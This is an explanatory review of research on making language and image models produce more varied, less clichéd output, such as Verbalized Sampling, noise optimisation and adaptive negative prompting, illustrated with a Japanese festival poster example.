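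Experiments with language models have mostly used the model's own earlier answers rather than a list of banned motifs. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had models write 30 answers in a single conversation by repeatedly asking for another. On a variety scale from 0 (all the same) to 100, poems scored 14.9, compared with 11.4 when every request started a new conversation. Stories scored 26.0, compared with 22.2.

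Jokes improved far more, from 30.0 to 57.6, because starting a new conversation for each joke had worked so badly. Five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same one, about a car that got a flat tyre from a fork in the road. When that joke is already in the conversation, the model can avoid repeating it.

A stricter version, called Negative Sampling, shows the model its earlier answer and asks for a different one. *GENIE* (2026), a study of novelty in stories, found that the method changed most features of the stories, but only slightly.

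### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Verbalized Sampling, asks the model for several answers at once and for an estimate of how likely each one is. The user or a program then draws one, either according to the stated probabilities or from the unlikely end of the list. For the festival poster, the prompt could read:

> Propose five concepts for a poster advertising a festival of Japanese culture. Describe each in about 40 words, including the main motif, setting, viewpoint and style. Next to each, write the probability, from 0 to 1, that you would give that answer to this request. Choose the five at random from everything you might suggest, but leave out any with a probability of 0.10 or more.

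The user then gives the chosen description to an image generator. The standard version of the method omits the last condition, so it allows obvious concepts as well as unusual ones.

The method relies on the idea that each request has its own most likely answer. Suppose raters prefer familiar text, and preference tuning has therefore narrowed the chatbot so much that it gives only the most likely answer to any request. If the user asks for one concept, it always suggests blossom. If the user asks for four, it lists blossom, Fuji, torii and lockers, and picking one at random gives each a 25% chance. If the user also asks for probabilities, the most likely answer is a list with realistic ones, such as 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Picking from the list with those probabilities restores the mix the model had before tuning.

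But restoring that mix also brings back its clichés. In this example, the lockers have a 5% chance with Verbalized Sampling and a 25% chance with the plain list. A client who wants something less typical therefore needs the unlikely ideas on the list.

The stated probabilities are also only text that the model writes, not readings of its internal calculations. *Public Perception of AI Creativity with Verbalized Sampling* (Boukens, 2026) used the method to request image descriptions for the prompt "a bear in the forest", ordered from most to least probable. The stated probabilities were 0.09, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.03, which are out of order. The supposedly most likely description was a grizzly bear made of soap bubbles, floating in a void, and it seems unlikely that a model would draw this for nearly one request in ten.

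Very low limits can also fail. When Zhang and colleagues asked factual questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, limits below 0.01 often produced no answer. GPT-4.1 gave the widest range of answers with a limit of around 0.1.

### How much the probabilities add

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table shows the average variety on the same 0–100 scale.

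| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, after step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 23.2 | 39.9 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five answers with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as with ordinary prompting. Most of that gain came from asking for five answers at once, which accounted for 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Asking for probabilities as well added the rest.

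Adding probabilities made more difference in people's ratings. In a smaller test, 30 people per task rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Stories averaged 2.74 with ordinary prompting, 2.76 with the plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. Poems averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Jokes averaged 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so nearly all the improvement again came from the list.

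None of these measures shows whether the answers are new. When asked for a joke about cars, the model prompted with Verbalized Sampling gave five different puns, including that a Jedi drives a "Toy-Yoda" and a sheep drives a "Lamborghini". This is clearly better than five jokes about flat tyres, but many readers will have heard these two puns before.

Asking for five answers lowered the quality of each, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whether or not the prompt also asked for probabilities. The drop was larger in smaller models. Adding reasoning before the list prevented the drop and even raised quality in larger models. The larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. If this trend holds, current models should benefit at least as much as those in the study, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

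An independent test was less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used questions with many possible answers to compare the method with simply asking for all the answers. The table shows how much of the range of answers each model covered when it could give up to 100.

| Model and place of the instruction | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
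| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| Llama 8B, user's message | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |

Asking for probabilities helped Llama whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message, but it made GPT-4o worse in one of those positions. Moving the instruction from the system prompt to the user's message changed GPT-4o's results much more than adding probabilities did. The questions were simple, and inventing a poster is a different task, but the result is a reason to try a list without probabilities first.

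Prompting also seems unable to recover all the variety that post-training removes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two thirds of it. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested several versions of a model with the same Verbalized Sampling prompt. A version with some layers restored to their state before post-training still gave a wider range of correct answers.

### Descriptions for image models

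Zhang and colleagues asked for a one-paragraph image prompt of an astronaut riding a horse. Ordinary prompting produced five photorealistic scenes, all shot with an 85 mm lens, four in a desert at golden hour and one on a plain resembling the Moon. Verbalized Sampling produced a cinematic Moon scene, a chrome horse in a neon desert, a storybook watercolour, a science-fiction western with two suns, and a Baroque oil painting. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses less boring* shows the resulting pictures, with five nearly identical images in the top row and five in different styles in the bottom row.

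This is a single example, and much of its variety is in style. The astronaut and the horse had to stay because they were in the prompt, but cherry blossom isn't in the festival prompt. Five concepts could still show blossom as a woodblock print, a watercolour, a neon sign, an oil painting and a paper cut-out, and score well for variety despite using the same cliché. Adding "use a different main motif in each concept" to the prompt might prevent this.

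Boukens tested the effect on viewers. For each of ten short prompts, such as "a boat on water", a language model wrote five longer descriptions and gave each a probability. Boukens sent the description with the lowest probability to an image generator and always kept the first picture. The comparison pictures, one per prompt, came directly from the short prompts. Thirty people rated all 20 pictures on statements such as "I have rarely seen something like this", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5.

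| Rating | Short prompt | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.50 | 3.28 |
| Novelty | 2.15 | 2.98 |
| Surprise | 2.35 | 3.04 |
| Visually pleasing | 3.16 | 3.38 |
| Useful in a real context | 2.90 | 2.92 |

The differences in creativity, novelty and surprise are too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in usefulness is close to zero, similar to the result for AI advertisements in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Some participants also saw the longer description or an explanation of the method, which did not significantly change the gap between the two kinds of picture.

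The experiment can't show that Verbalized Sampling caused the improvement. One set of pictures came from a few words and the other from a detailed description, so any detailed description might have worked as well. A fair comparison would replace the short prompt with the first description a language model writes when simply asked to expand it.

The selected descriptions also show two ways the method can fail. The bear became a carved Scandinavian folk-art figure on a white studio background, and none of the five candidates mentioned a forest. A festival poster chosen by the same rule might be striking but have nothing to do with the festival. For "a boat on water", the method selected a Venetian gondola in heavy fog, with a stated probability of 0.03. Although a gondola may be an unlikely choice of boat, it is the most obvious one for Venice.

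### Which features of a story change

A single score for variety can't show whether a new story has a different plot or only different wording. The GENIE method therefore scores six features separately. A language model writes questions about each feature, such as where the story takes place, and another compares the story's answers with those of a reference collection. For one question q, the novelty of story d is

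$$G(d,q)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(a_d,a_p)\bigr)$$

Here D is the collection, a_d and a_p are the answers for the new story and for story p in the collection, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Suppose 80 of 100 stories take place in a lighthouse and the other 20 in places with nothing in common with a lighthouse. A new story set in a lighthouse scores 0.20, while one set in a public bath unlike any of the 100 settings scores 1. A feature's score is the average over its questions.

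The researchers tested four remedies on five open models, using 50 story prompts. The remedies were Verbalized Sampling, Negative Sampling, having the model write a detailed outline first, and Conformative Decoding. Conformative Decoding chooses each word by combining a model's predictions from before and after post-training, so it needs access to both versions. The table shows how much each remedy raised the novelty score. An asterisk marks differences too large to plausibly be due to chance.

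| Feature | Negative Sampling | Verbalized Sampling | Conformative Decoding | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 0.03* | 0.04* | 0.02* | 0.00 |
| Characters | 0.02* | 0.03* | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Plot | 0.02* | 0.02* | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Style | 0.02* | 0.02* | 0.00 | 0.02* |
| Social atmosphere | 0.01* | 0.03* | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Perspective | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03* |

Verbalized Sampling looks best, but its stories averaged only 98 words, compared with 488 in the reference collection, and stories that short can differ from full ones simply because of their length. Negative Sampling is therefore the most convincing of the four methods, since its stories averaged 510 words and changed in every feature except perspective. Outlining was the most disappointing, because the model planned the setting and plot explicitly, yet neither became more novel. Perhaps the outlines themselves were already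 typical.

The researchers call all these gains small, comparing them with a rise of 0.35 in the perspective score when they deliberately rewrote stories from another point of view. But perspective responded more to rewriting than any other feature. Giving a story a different plot raised its plot score by only 0.05, from 0.67 to 0.72, so a gain of 0.02 from a single extra instruction is modest rather than negligible.

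The reference collection contains only stories by 21 language models, so a high score means that a story differs from what models usually write. The story may still be familiar to human readers. For example, a country-house murder would score well if most of the collection were about lighthouses, even though people have read many such stories.

### Concepts first, pictures second

A language model can also propose several concepts for a person to look at, instead of writing a single description for an image generator. DesignAID, a tool for designers, uses a language model to write a range of different ideas and an image generator to draw them. Designers don't have to write the image prompts themselves, which they had to do in the chatbot-avatar experiment.

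In a study with 87 designers recruited online, participants rated pictures generated from words as more inspiring, enjoyable and useful than Pinterest search results. Making the ideas highly diverse made the generated pictures somewhat more inspiring but no more enjoyable or useful, and it lowered all the ratings for image search. This may be because very different search results have less to do with the task, while a generator can draw even an odd idea to fit it. The ratings describe how the designers felt about the tool, so they don't show whether it led to less typical designs.

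Sakura Vision is a customised version of ChatGPT that shows contemporary people and places in response to short, simple prompts, so users don't have to specify the nationality or the scene each time. In a magazine article about the tool, also titled *Sakura Vision*, Watanabe (2024) observes that asking ChatGPT for Japanese people doing something often produces kimonos and traditional rooms, which are far from most people's lives in Japan today.

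This approach replaces one default with another. That suits someone who needs an ordinary office in Osaka for a presentation, and the new default is closer to daily life. But contemporary Japan has clichés too, such as neon signs and Shibuya Crossing, and a tool that always drew those would be no more varied than before. Counting kimonos and crossings in pictures from ordinary ChatGPT and from Sakura Vision, using the same prompts, would show how much the tool changes and what takes the kimonos' place. (Sakura, as it happens, is Japanese for cherry blossom.)

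### Choosing from the list

All of these methods still require someone to choose among the ideas, and a simple rule can choose badly, as the bear without a forest shows. Asking the model to choose may not help much either, since GPT-4o judged its own ideas poorly in the egg task. The festival's organisers know what visitors will do there and which motifs local people will recognise, so they can better judge that the shoe lockers are a good idea and the soap bubbles are not.

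Judging the prompt itself would also require more than one list. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who work with language models said that a single output can give a misleading impression of a model. One recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand in ChatGPT to find rare behaviour. For the poster, ten runs of the same prompt would show whether the model produces fifty different ideas or repeats the same five.

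Even if the fifty ideas were different from one another, they could be familiar to the public, or another festival could get the same fifty from the same prompt, so the organisers would also have to look at existing posters.

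## Trials of methods that change sampling or training

The festival's organisers can change only their request. Someone who runs an open model can also change the starting noise, the steps that turn it into a picture, or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Some researchers do this to make the images for one prompt more varied. Others look for content the model would rarely produce, or alter the kind of language model that proposes concepts and rewrites prompts.

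### Weaker guidance and a blurred prompt

Turning guidance down is the simplest way to get more variety, because strong guidance favours the motifs that make a subject easy to recognise. But the images then follow the prompt less closely. As a compromise, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2024) proposed applying guidance only in the middle of sampling. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, tested this on FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt and found that it barely increased variety. By the Vendi Score, the eight images were equivalent to 2.77 distinct ones with ordinary sampling and 2.88 with time-limited guidance.

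Condition annealing, which Sadat and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt and removes it as the picture takes shape. The early steps, which settle much of the layout, therefore work from a vague version of the prompt.

Yadav, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, retested condition annealing on two fast models, with ten images for each of 2,000 photo captions. On FLUX.1-schnell, the number of distinct images rose from 2.79 to 3.43, and the images matched their captions almost as well as before. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, it rose from 2.53 to 5.89, the study's best result for variety. But the CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their captions, fell from 26.8 to 22.6, so many of these images probably no longer showed what the caption described.

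Yadav and colleagues also cite a comparison between a fast model and its original, which the earlier test of few-step models lacked. Gandikota and Bau found that images from a fast version of SDXL differed from each other 22% less than images from the original. They traced the loss to the first step, so they let the original model take that step and the fast model take the rest. When Yadav and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the number of distinct images rose from 2.53 to 3.30 with almost no loss in caption match. However, the method needs twice as much memory because both models must be loaded at once.

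### Optimising the starting noise

A new seed may give a picture much like the old one. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) search for starting noises that lead to different pictures, without changing the image model or the prompt.

The program draws four random noises and generates an image from each. Other programs then score how much the four images differ and how good each one is. By working backwards through the image model, the program calculates how a small change to each noise would affect these scores. It adjusts the noises, generates four new images and repeats the process until the images differ enough or the computing budget runs out. At each round, it tries to lower

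$$L=-\frac{\lambda_q}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} r(x_i)\;-\;\lambda_d V\;+\;\frac{\lambda_n}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} R(z_i)$$

Here B is the number of images, r(xᵢ) is the quality of image i, and V is the variety of the whole set. R(zᵢ) penalizes noise whose overall strength is unusual for random noise, because an image model may produce poor images from noise unlike any it was trained on. The three λs set the weight of each term.

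If V, the measure of variety, is the average difference between pairs of images, which is the obvious choice, one odd image can raise it a lot. For example, when three posters are identical and the fourth is completely different, three of the six pairs have the maximum difference, so the average is half the maximum. The Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images, is about 1.75 for the same set, which is closer to how a client would judge it. In a user study, people preferred the sets that Harrington and colleagues had optimised with scores for the whole set, such as the Vendi Score.

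The table shows the main results for four images per prompt. "Best of 64" is an earlier method that starts with 64 candidates and keeps four that differ. Visual difference comes from DreamSim, a program that imitates human judgements of similarity, and predicted preference comes from HPSv2, a program that estimates how much people would like an image.

| Model and method | Visual difference | Distinct images, out of 4 | Predicted preference |
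|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, ordinary sampling | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo, best of 64 | 0.336 | 2.77 | 0.273 |
| SDXL-Turbo, optimised noise | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, ordinary sampling | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, best of 64 | 0.413 | 2.47 | 0.296 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, optimised noise | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

The perfect 4.00 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Vendi Score relies on the same image features as the score that the program optimised, and so measures something very close to the program's target. Visual difference is a fairer test because the program did not optimise it, and it rose by 74% for SDXL-Turbo and 45% for FLUX.1-schnell. The program did optimise predicted preference, so the small rise for SDXL-Turbo is weak evidence of better pictures. For FLUX.1-schnell, predicted preference fell despite being optimised.

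The optimised images differed mainly in colour, pose, shape, background and style. The objective does not reward a change of motif more than an equally large change of colour, so a festival client might get four pictures of cherry blossom, one at night, one in watercolour, one seen from below and one in a vase.

Harrington and colleagues also noticed that the program mostly changed the coarse structure of the noise and left the fine grain alone. They therefore tried starting with "pink" noise, which has more coarse structure than the usual kind. Without any optimisation, this raised visual difference for FLUX.1-schnell from 0.307 to 0.362, while predicted preference fell from 0.304 to 0.297. The gain is modest, but it takes almost no extra time. With SDXL-Turbo, the full method starting from pink noise needed about two seconds to overtake the best-of-64 method, which took 11.

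Even with long prompts, averaging 67 words, FLUX.1-schnell produced similar images for each prompt, and optimising the noise still made them more varied.

### Pushing the images apart inside the model

Feature self-guidance, a method from Bhat and colleagues, changes the image model's internal signals while it generates a picture, and leaves the starting noise unchanged. FLUX.1-dev passes each unfinished picture through 57 blocks in sequence. The method changes the output of the second block, and only during the early steps.

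The model draws all the images for a prompt at the same time, so a program can compare their internal signals and move them apart. It lowers the score

$$G=\log\ \underset{i,j}{\operatorname{mean}}\ e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau}$$

where hᵢ is the signal for image i, sim is the similarity of two signals, and τ is 0.5. The exponential gives the most similar pairs the most weight. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 counts 2.2 times as much as a pair with 0.5.

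Signals that move too far apart may no longer correspond to any sensible picture. The method therefore sends them through the second block again, which pulls them back towards values typical of the model's training. The final signal mixes the corrected and uncorrected versions, 40% to 60%. A larger corrected share makes the images fit the prompt better but vary less.

| Method, with eight images per prompt | Time in seconds | Distinct images, out of 8 | Visual difference | CLIPScore |
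|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.59 | 2.77 | 0.27 | 32.43 |
| Time-limited guidance | 1.59 | 2.88 | 0.28 | 32.46 |
| Best of 128 | 4.55 | 3.61 | 0.37 | 32.37 |
| Feature self-guidance | 1.70 | 3.57 | 0.40 | 32.05 |

Feature self-guidance produced about as much variety as choosing eight images from 128 candidates, in much less time, but eight images were still equivalent to fewer than four distinct ones. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the method may inherit the biases of the model it runs on. If a model strongly associates Japan with cherry blossom, moving its signals apart may only produce different pictures of cherry blossom.

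STRIDE, a method proposed by Yadav and colleagues, also works on internal signals, but it adds noise instead of comparing images. It restricts the noise to the directions in which the signals for that picture already vary most. With FLUX.1-schnell, this lowered the average similarity between images from 0.738 to 0.683, while unrestricted noise made the images more alike, raising the average to 0.762. Bhat and colleagues, however, found that unrestricted noise increased variety with FLUX.1-dev. The results may differ because FLUX.1-schnell drew each picture in a single step and FLUX.1-dev in 28, but the two teams also used different kinds of noise.

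Yadav and colleagues surveyed 119 people, who judged the STRIDE images more varied than the ordinary ones in 67.9% of 1,370 answers. The paper's claim that STRIDE beats every comparable method is too strong. On FLUX.1-schnell, condition annealing gave more variety and a higher predicted preference, while the STRIDE images matched their captions better and were, as a group, closer to real photographs.

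### Naming the obvious and steering away from it

A fixed list of things to avoid is written before anyone knows what a model will draw from a particular seed. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that builds the list while the picture forms.

Suppose the prompt asks for a new type of pet. After each step, the image model's current prediction gives a rough view of the finished picture, and the program asks a vision-language model what type of pet it shows. If the answer is "cat", the program adds "cat" to the list, and the next step steers away from cats. The shape may then begin to look like a rabbit, so the program adds "rabbit" too. By the last step, the image model has moved away from every animal that the vision-language model recognised.

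The steering is a small change to guidance. The starting point is a prediction for the list instead of a prediction without the prompt:

$$\hat v = v_{\text{list}} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}}-v_{\text{list}})$$

Any weight w above 1 pushes the picture beyond the prompt's own prediction and further away from the things on the list.

Golan and colleagues generated 100 images each of pets, plants, garments and vehicles with Stable Diffusion 3.5. To measure novelty, they had GPT-4o try to assign each image to a known type. To measure validity, they used a GPT-4 model to check whether the image still belonged to the requested category.

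| Method | Novelty | Distinct images | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.07 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| Prompt with the word "creative" | 0.23 | 3.14 | 0.93 |
| Fixed list of 28 common types | 0.10 | 5.07 | 0.83 |
| List from another seed | 0.07 | 4.58 | 0.84 |
| Only the latest answer, no growing list | 0.06 | 4.36 | 0.88 |
| Growing list | 0.40 | 5.48 | 0.92 |

Adding "creative" to the prompt made the images more novel but no more varied, as one would expect if the model has a default version of a creative pet. The fixed list spread the images over more types, but nearly all of these were still familiar, and more of the images failed the validity check. The growing list did best on novelty and variety, and GPT-4o could not classify about 87% of its pets.

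That 87% partly reflects the design of the test, because the loop steers away from whatever one model can name and the score is higher for images that another model can't name. A user study is better evidence. Twenty-five people gave 3,200 responses comparing pairs of images for creativity and for how well they fitted the category. The growing list did well on both. Images from two earlier methods for unusual images, ConceptLab and C3, fitted the category less well. ConceptLab, for instance, produced cups that could not hold a drink.

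This approach has a problem with cultures that it doesn't have with imaginary pets, because the vision-language model labels anything it recognises, cliché or not. On the festival poster, it would label the cherry blossom but also the shoe lockers, if they began to appear, and the next step would steer the image away from both. A loop for cultural prompts would need a different question, such as which motif in the picture people would expect most. Golan and colleagues found that the wording of the question matters and that different categories need different questions.

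### Aiming for improbable images

In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (January 2026), Song and Elgammal try to measure how typical an image is and then move away from typical images, without using a list of known types.

They used Kandinsky 2.1, a model that first turns a prompt into a list of 768 numbers describing the picture and then draws the picture from that list. For a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", they generated 5,000 of these lists and compressed each to 50 numbers. They then fitted a Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics extended to 50 dimensions, which is high where typical vehicles lie and low far away from them. Finally, they adjusted the model's representation of the word "vehicle", or a small set of added weights, to lower

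$$L_{\text{creative}}=\log \hat G(e)$$

where Ĝ(e) is the height of the curve at the compressed list e.

The formula has no stopping point, because the curve keeps falling with distance, so Song and Elgammal use two safeguards to keep the subject recognisable. First, an "anchor" pulls the picture back when its numbers become too different from those of the original prompt. Second, a multimodal language model checks every 25 rounds whether a finished picture still shows, say, a fruit, and the run ends if it does not.

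Both safeguards were necessary. The images gradually stopped being fruit without the anchor, and the anchor alone did not prevent the program from drawing a human figure decorated with small fruits.

In another test, Song and Elgammal switched both safeguards off and asked people to rate pictures of aliens from 0 to 5. A 0 meant that the picture no longer showed an alien, and a 1 meant that it was boring, which was the score given to the ordinary alien. Ratings rose to around 4 for moderately improbable images, then fell to 0 as the images became even less probable. The five runs did not all follow the same path.

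People compared sets of three images, made by the new method with the safeguards on, to sets from ConceptLab and chose the more creative set. For each of the eight subjects, most preferred the new method, including 70.8% for aliens and 75% for vehicles. They were asked only about creativity, so the evidence for validity in this comparison comes from the checker.

A picture can also be improbable for dull reasons. When Song and Elgammal asked for handbags, the program made the images less probable first by changing the background and then by adopting an unattractive style. It produced new shapes and patterns only after they marked both results as regions to avoid. When they adjusted the word "creative" in the prompt instead of "handbag", the images tended to end up with vivid colours. A program steered towards improbable festival posters might likewise keep the cherry blossom and turn it bright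 green.

### Changing the language model

A language model often chooses the motif before the image model starts, so making its ideas less predictable could help too. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityNeuro*, change a model's weights directly, without training it on examples. They give the model contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and calculate how important each weight is for each kind:

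$$S_{ij}=\sum |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert$$

Here |Wᵢⱼ| is the size of a weight, ‖xⱼ‖ is the strength of the signal that reaches it, and the sum covers every token of the instructions. The method selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative instructions but not for the others. It then multiplies them by 1 + α, where α sets the strength of the change.

Researchers tested six small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on the task from Uzzi's classroom of listing ten words as different from each other as possible. Before the change, each model's ten most common words made up an average of 25.5% of all the words it gave. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. The change lowered the average share of the top ten to 15.3%. It also raised the models' average score to the 94th percentile of people, compared with the 88th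 when the researchers only changed the prompt.

Schapiro and colleagues picked the best settings for each model on this same test, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. They then tried those settings on two other tasks, thinking of uses for everyday objects and inventing challenges for a game show, and 720 people rated the answers. Originality rose by 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges. One of the top-rated uses for a book was hollowing out its pages to make a giant marimba, while a top-rated answer from an unchanged model was a planter.

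People rated the new uses as less useful, and the models' scores on a test of factual knowledge fell by 3.1 percentage points. When the researchers tried to avoid changing the weights that mattered for factual questions, the scores fell by a further 0.7 points. The ideas were less expected, but each model still tended to repeat its own, and its answers to the same task were only 2.4% less similar for the uses and 5.5% less similar for the challenges.

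Training can instead reward answers that are both rare and good. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026), a survey of a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method by Chung and colleagues that gives more weight to the rarer high-quality examples. Suppose that 90 of 100 equally good stories are set in lighthouses. If each of the other ten counts nine times as much in training, a perfectly trained model would use lighthouses half the time instead of 90% of the time.

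The same idea works in preference tuning. If raters' taste for typical text adds a bonus for probable answers, a developer can subtract one:

$$r(x)=u(x)-\gamma\log\pi_0(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}\,e^{\,u(x)/\beta}$$

As before, u is real quality, π₀ is the model before tuning, β sets the penalty for moving away from it, and γ sets the bonus for rarity. A model might draw cherry blossom 40% of the time, Mount Fuji 25%, a street 20% and an office 15%, all equally good. With γ at half of β, tuning changes these shares to 32%, 25%, 23% and 20%. With γ equal to β, each share is 25%. Without u, the bonus would favour rare mistakes as much as rare ideas.

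Singla and colleagues also mention methods that reward a whole set of answers for its variety, which the tuning of Lens did not do. They call maintaining quality the key challenge for all such methods. They also point out that most of the research tests models working alone, so it doesn't show whether people working with them would do better.

Ordinary fine-tuning on enough human examples may also be enough to correct a model's variety. Skobelev and colleagues found in September 2026 that it can correct too much variety as well as too little. They measured how similar a model's programs for one coding task were to each other, and divided that by the similarity among human programmers' solutions. A ratio of 1 means the same variety as people, and higher values mean less variety. Before fine-tuning, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models were too varied, and the two Gemma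 models were not varied enough. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to 1.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can make a model's answers less varied. On the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, the smallest Qwen model's answers were about as varied as people's at first, but after a little fine-tuning they matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of human variety on all three surveys.

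A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. If 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no, two people agree 58% of the time. Two answers from a model that says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time also agree 58% of the time. The method also makes a model only as varied as its examples. After fine-tuning on existing posters for Japanese festivals, a model would presumably draw as much cherry blossom as the posters' designers did.

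### When an unlikely picture is wrong

Unlike a picture of an imaginary pet, a picture of Japan can be inaccurate. Suppose a model draws 1,000 festival posters, of which 900 show familiar motifs correctly, 70 look unusual because they contain a mistake, and 30 show something unusual and real. A poster picked at random has a 7% chance of containing a mistake, but one picked from the 100 unusual posters has a 70% chance.

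Telling the two kinds apart takes cultural knowledge. A robe closed the wrong way looks fine to most people outside Japan. A torii gate with three pillars looks like a typical AI error, but a shrine in Kyoto has one. A checker that only tests whether the picture still shows a Japanese festival could wrongly accept the robe and reject the gate.

The scores these methods use to limit changes to the image may also favour clichés. Harrington and colleagues used CLIPScore or predicted preference to maintain quality, and Song and Elgammal's anchor compares the picture with the prompt in a similar way to CLIPScore. In the CULTIVate tests, scores of this kind rose as pictures became more exaggerated. On a prompt about Japan, the quality term could therefore counteract the variety term's push away from cherry blossom.

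Forcing variety without regard to facts can produce inaccurate images, as happened with Google's Gemini in 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped the app from generating images of people and said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. These images would have scored better on a measure like GRADE, which gives higher scores for a more even spread of values.

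Google's tuning addressed a real problem, since a model that draws every doctor as a white man is also wrong. But a prompt can settle a feature without mentioning it. "A doctor" leaves race open, while "a German soldier in 1943" largely settles it. A request for a festival in eighteenth-century Kyoto likewise rules out neon signs without mentioning lighting. With the methods in this section, unlike Google's tuning, nobody chooses in advance which feature should vary. Noise optimisation, for instance, rewards any visible difference, whether or not it fits the prompt's time and place.

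None of these studies reports separate results for prompts about countries or cultures. Harrington and colleagues and Bhat and colleagues relied mainly on GenEval, a benchmark about objects and their number, colour and position. Golan and colleagues used everyday categories such as pets and vehicles, and Song and Elgammal added aliens and handbags. Skobelev and colleagues came closest to a cultural test by using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The three models that had too little variety were further from human variety on this survey than on the two American ones, and fine-tuning corrected that as well. But the answers were multiple-choice, so the result is weak evidence about pictures. A basic test of the image methods would be to run the festival prompt with and without each method, count the motifs, and ask people in Japan which of the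 unfamiliar motifs are real.
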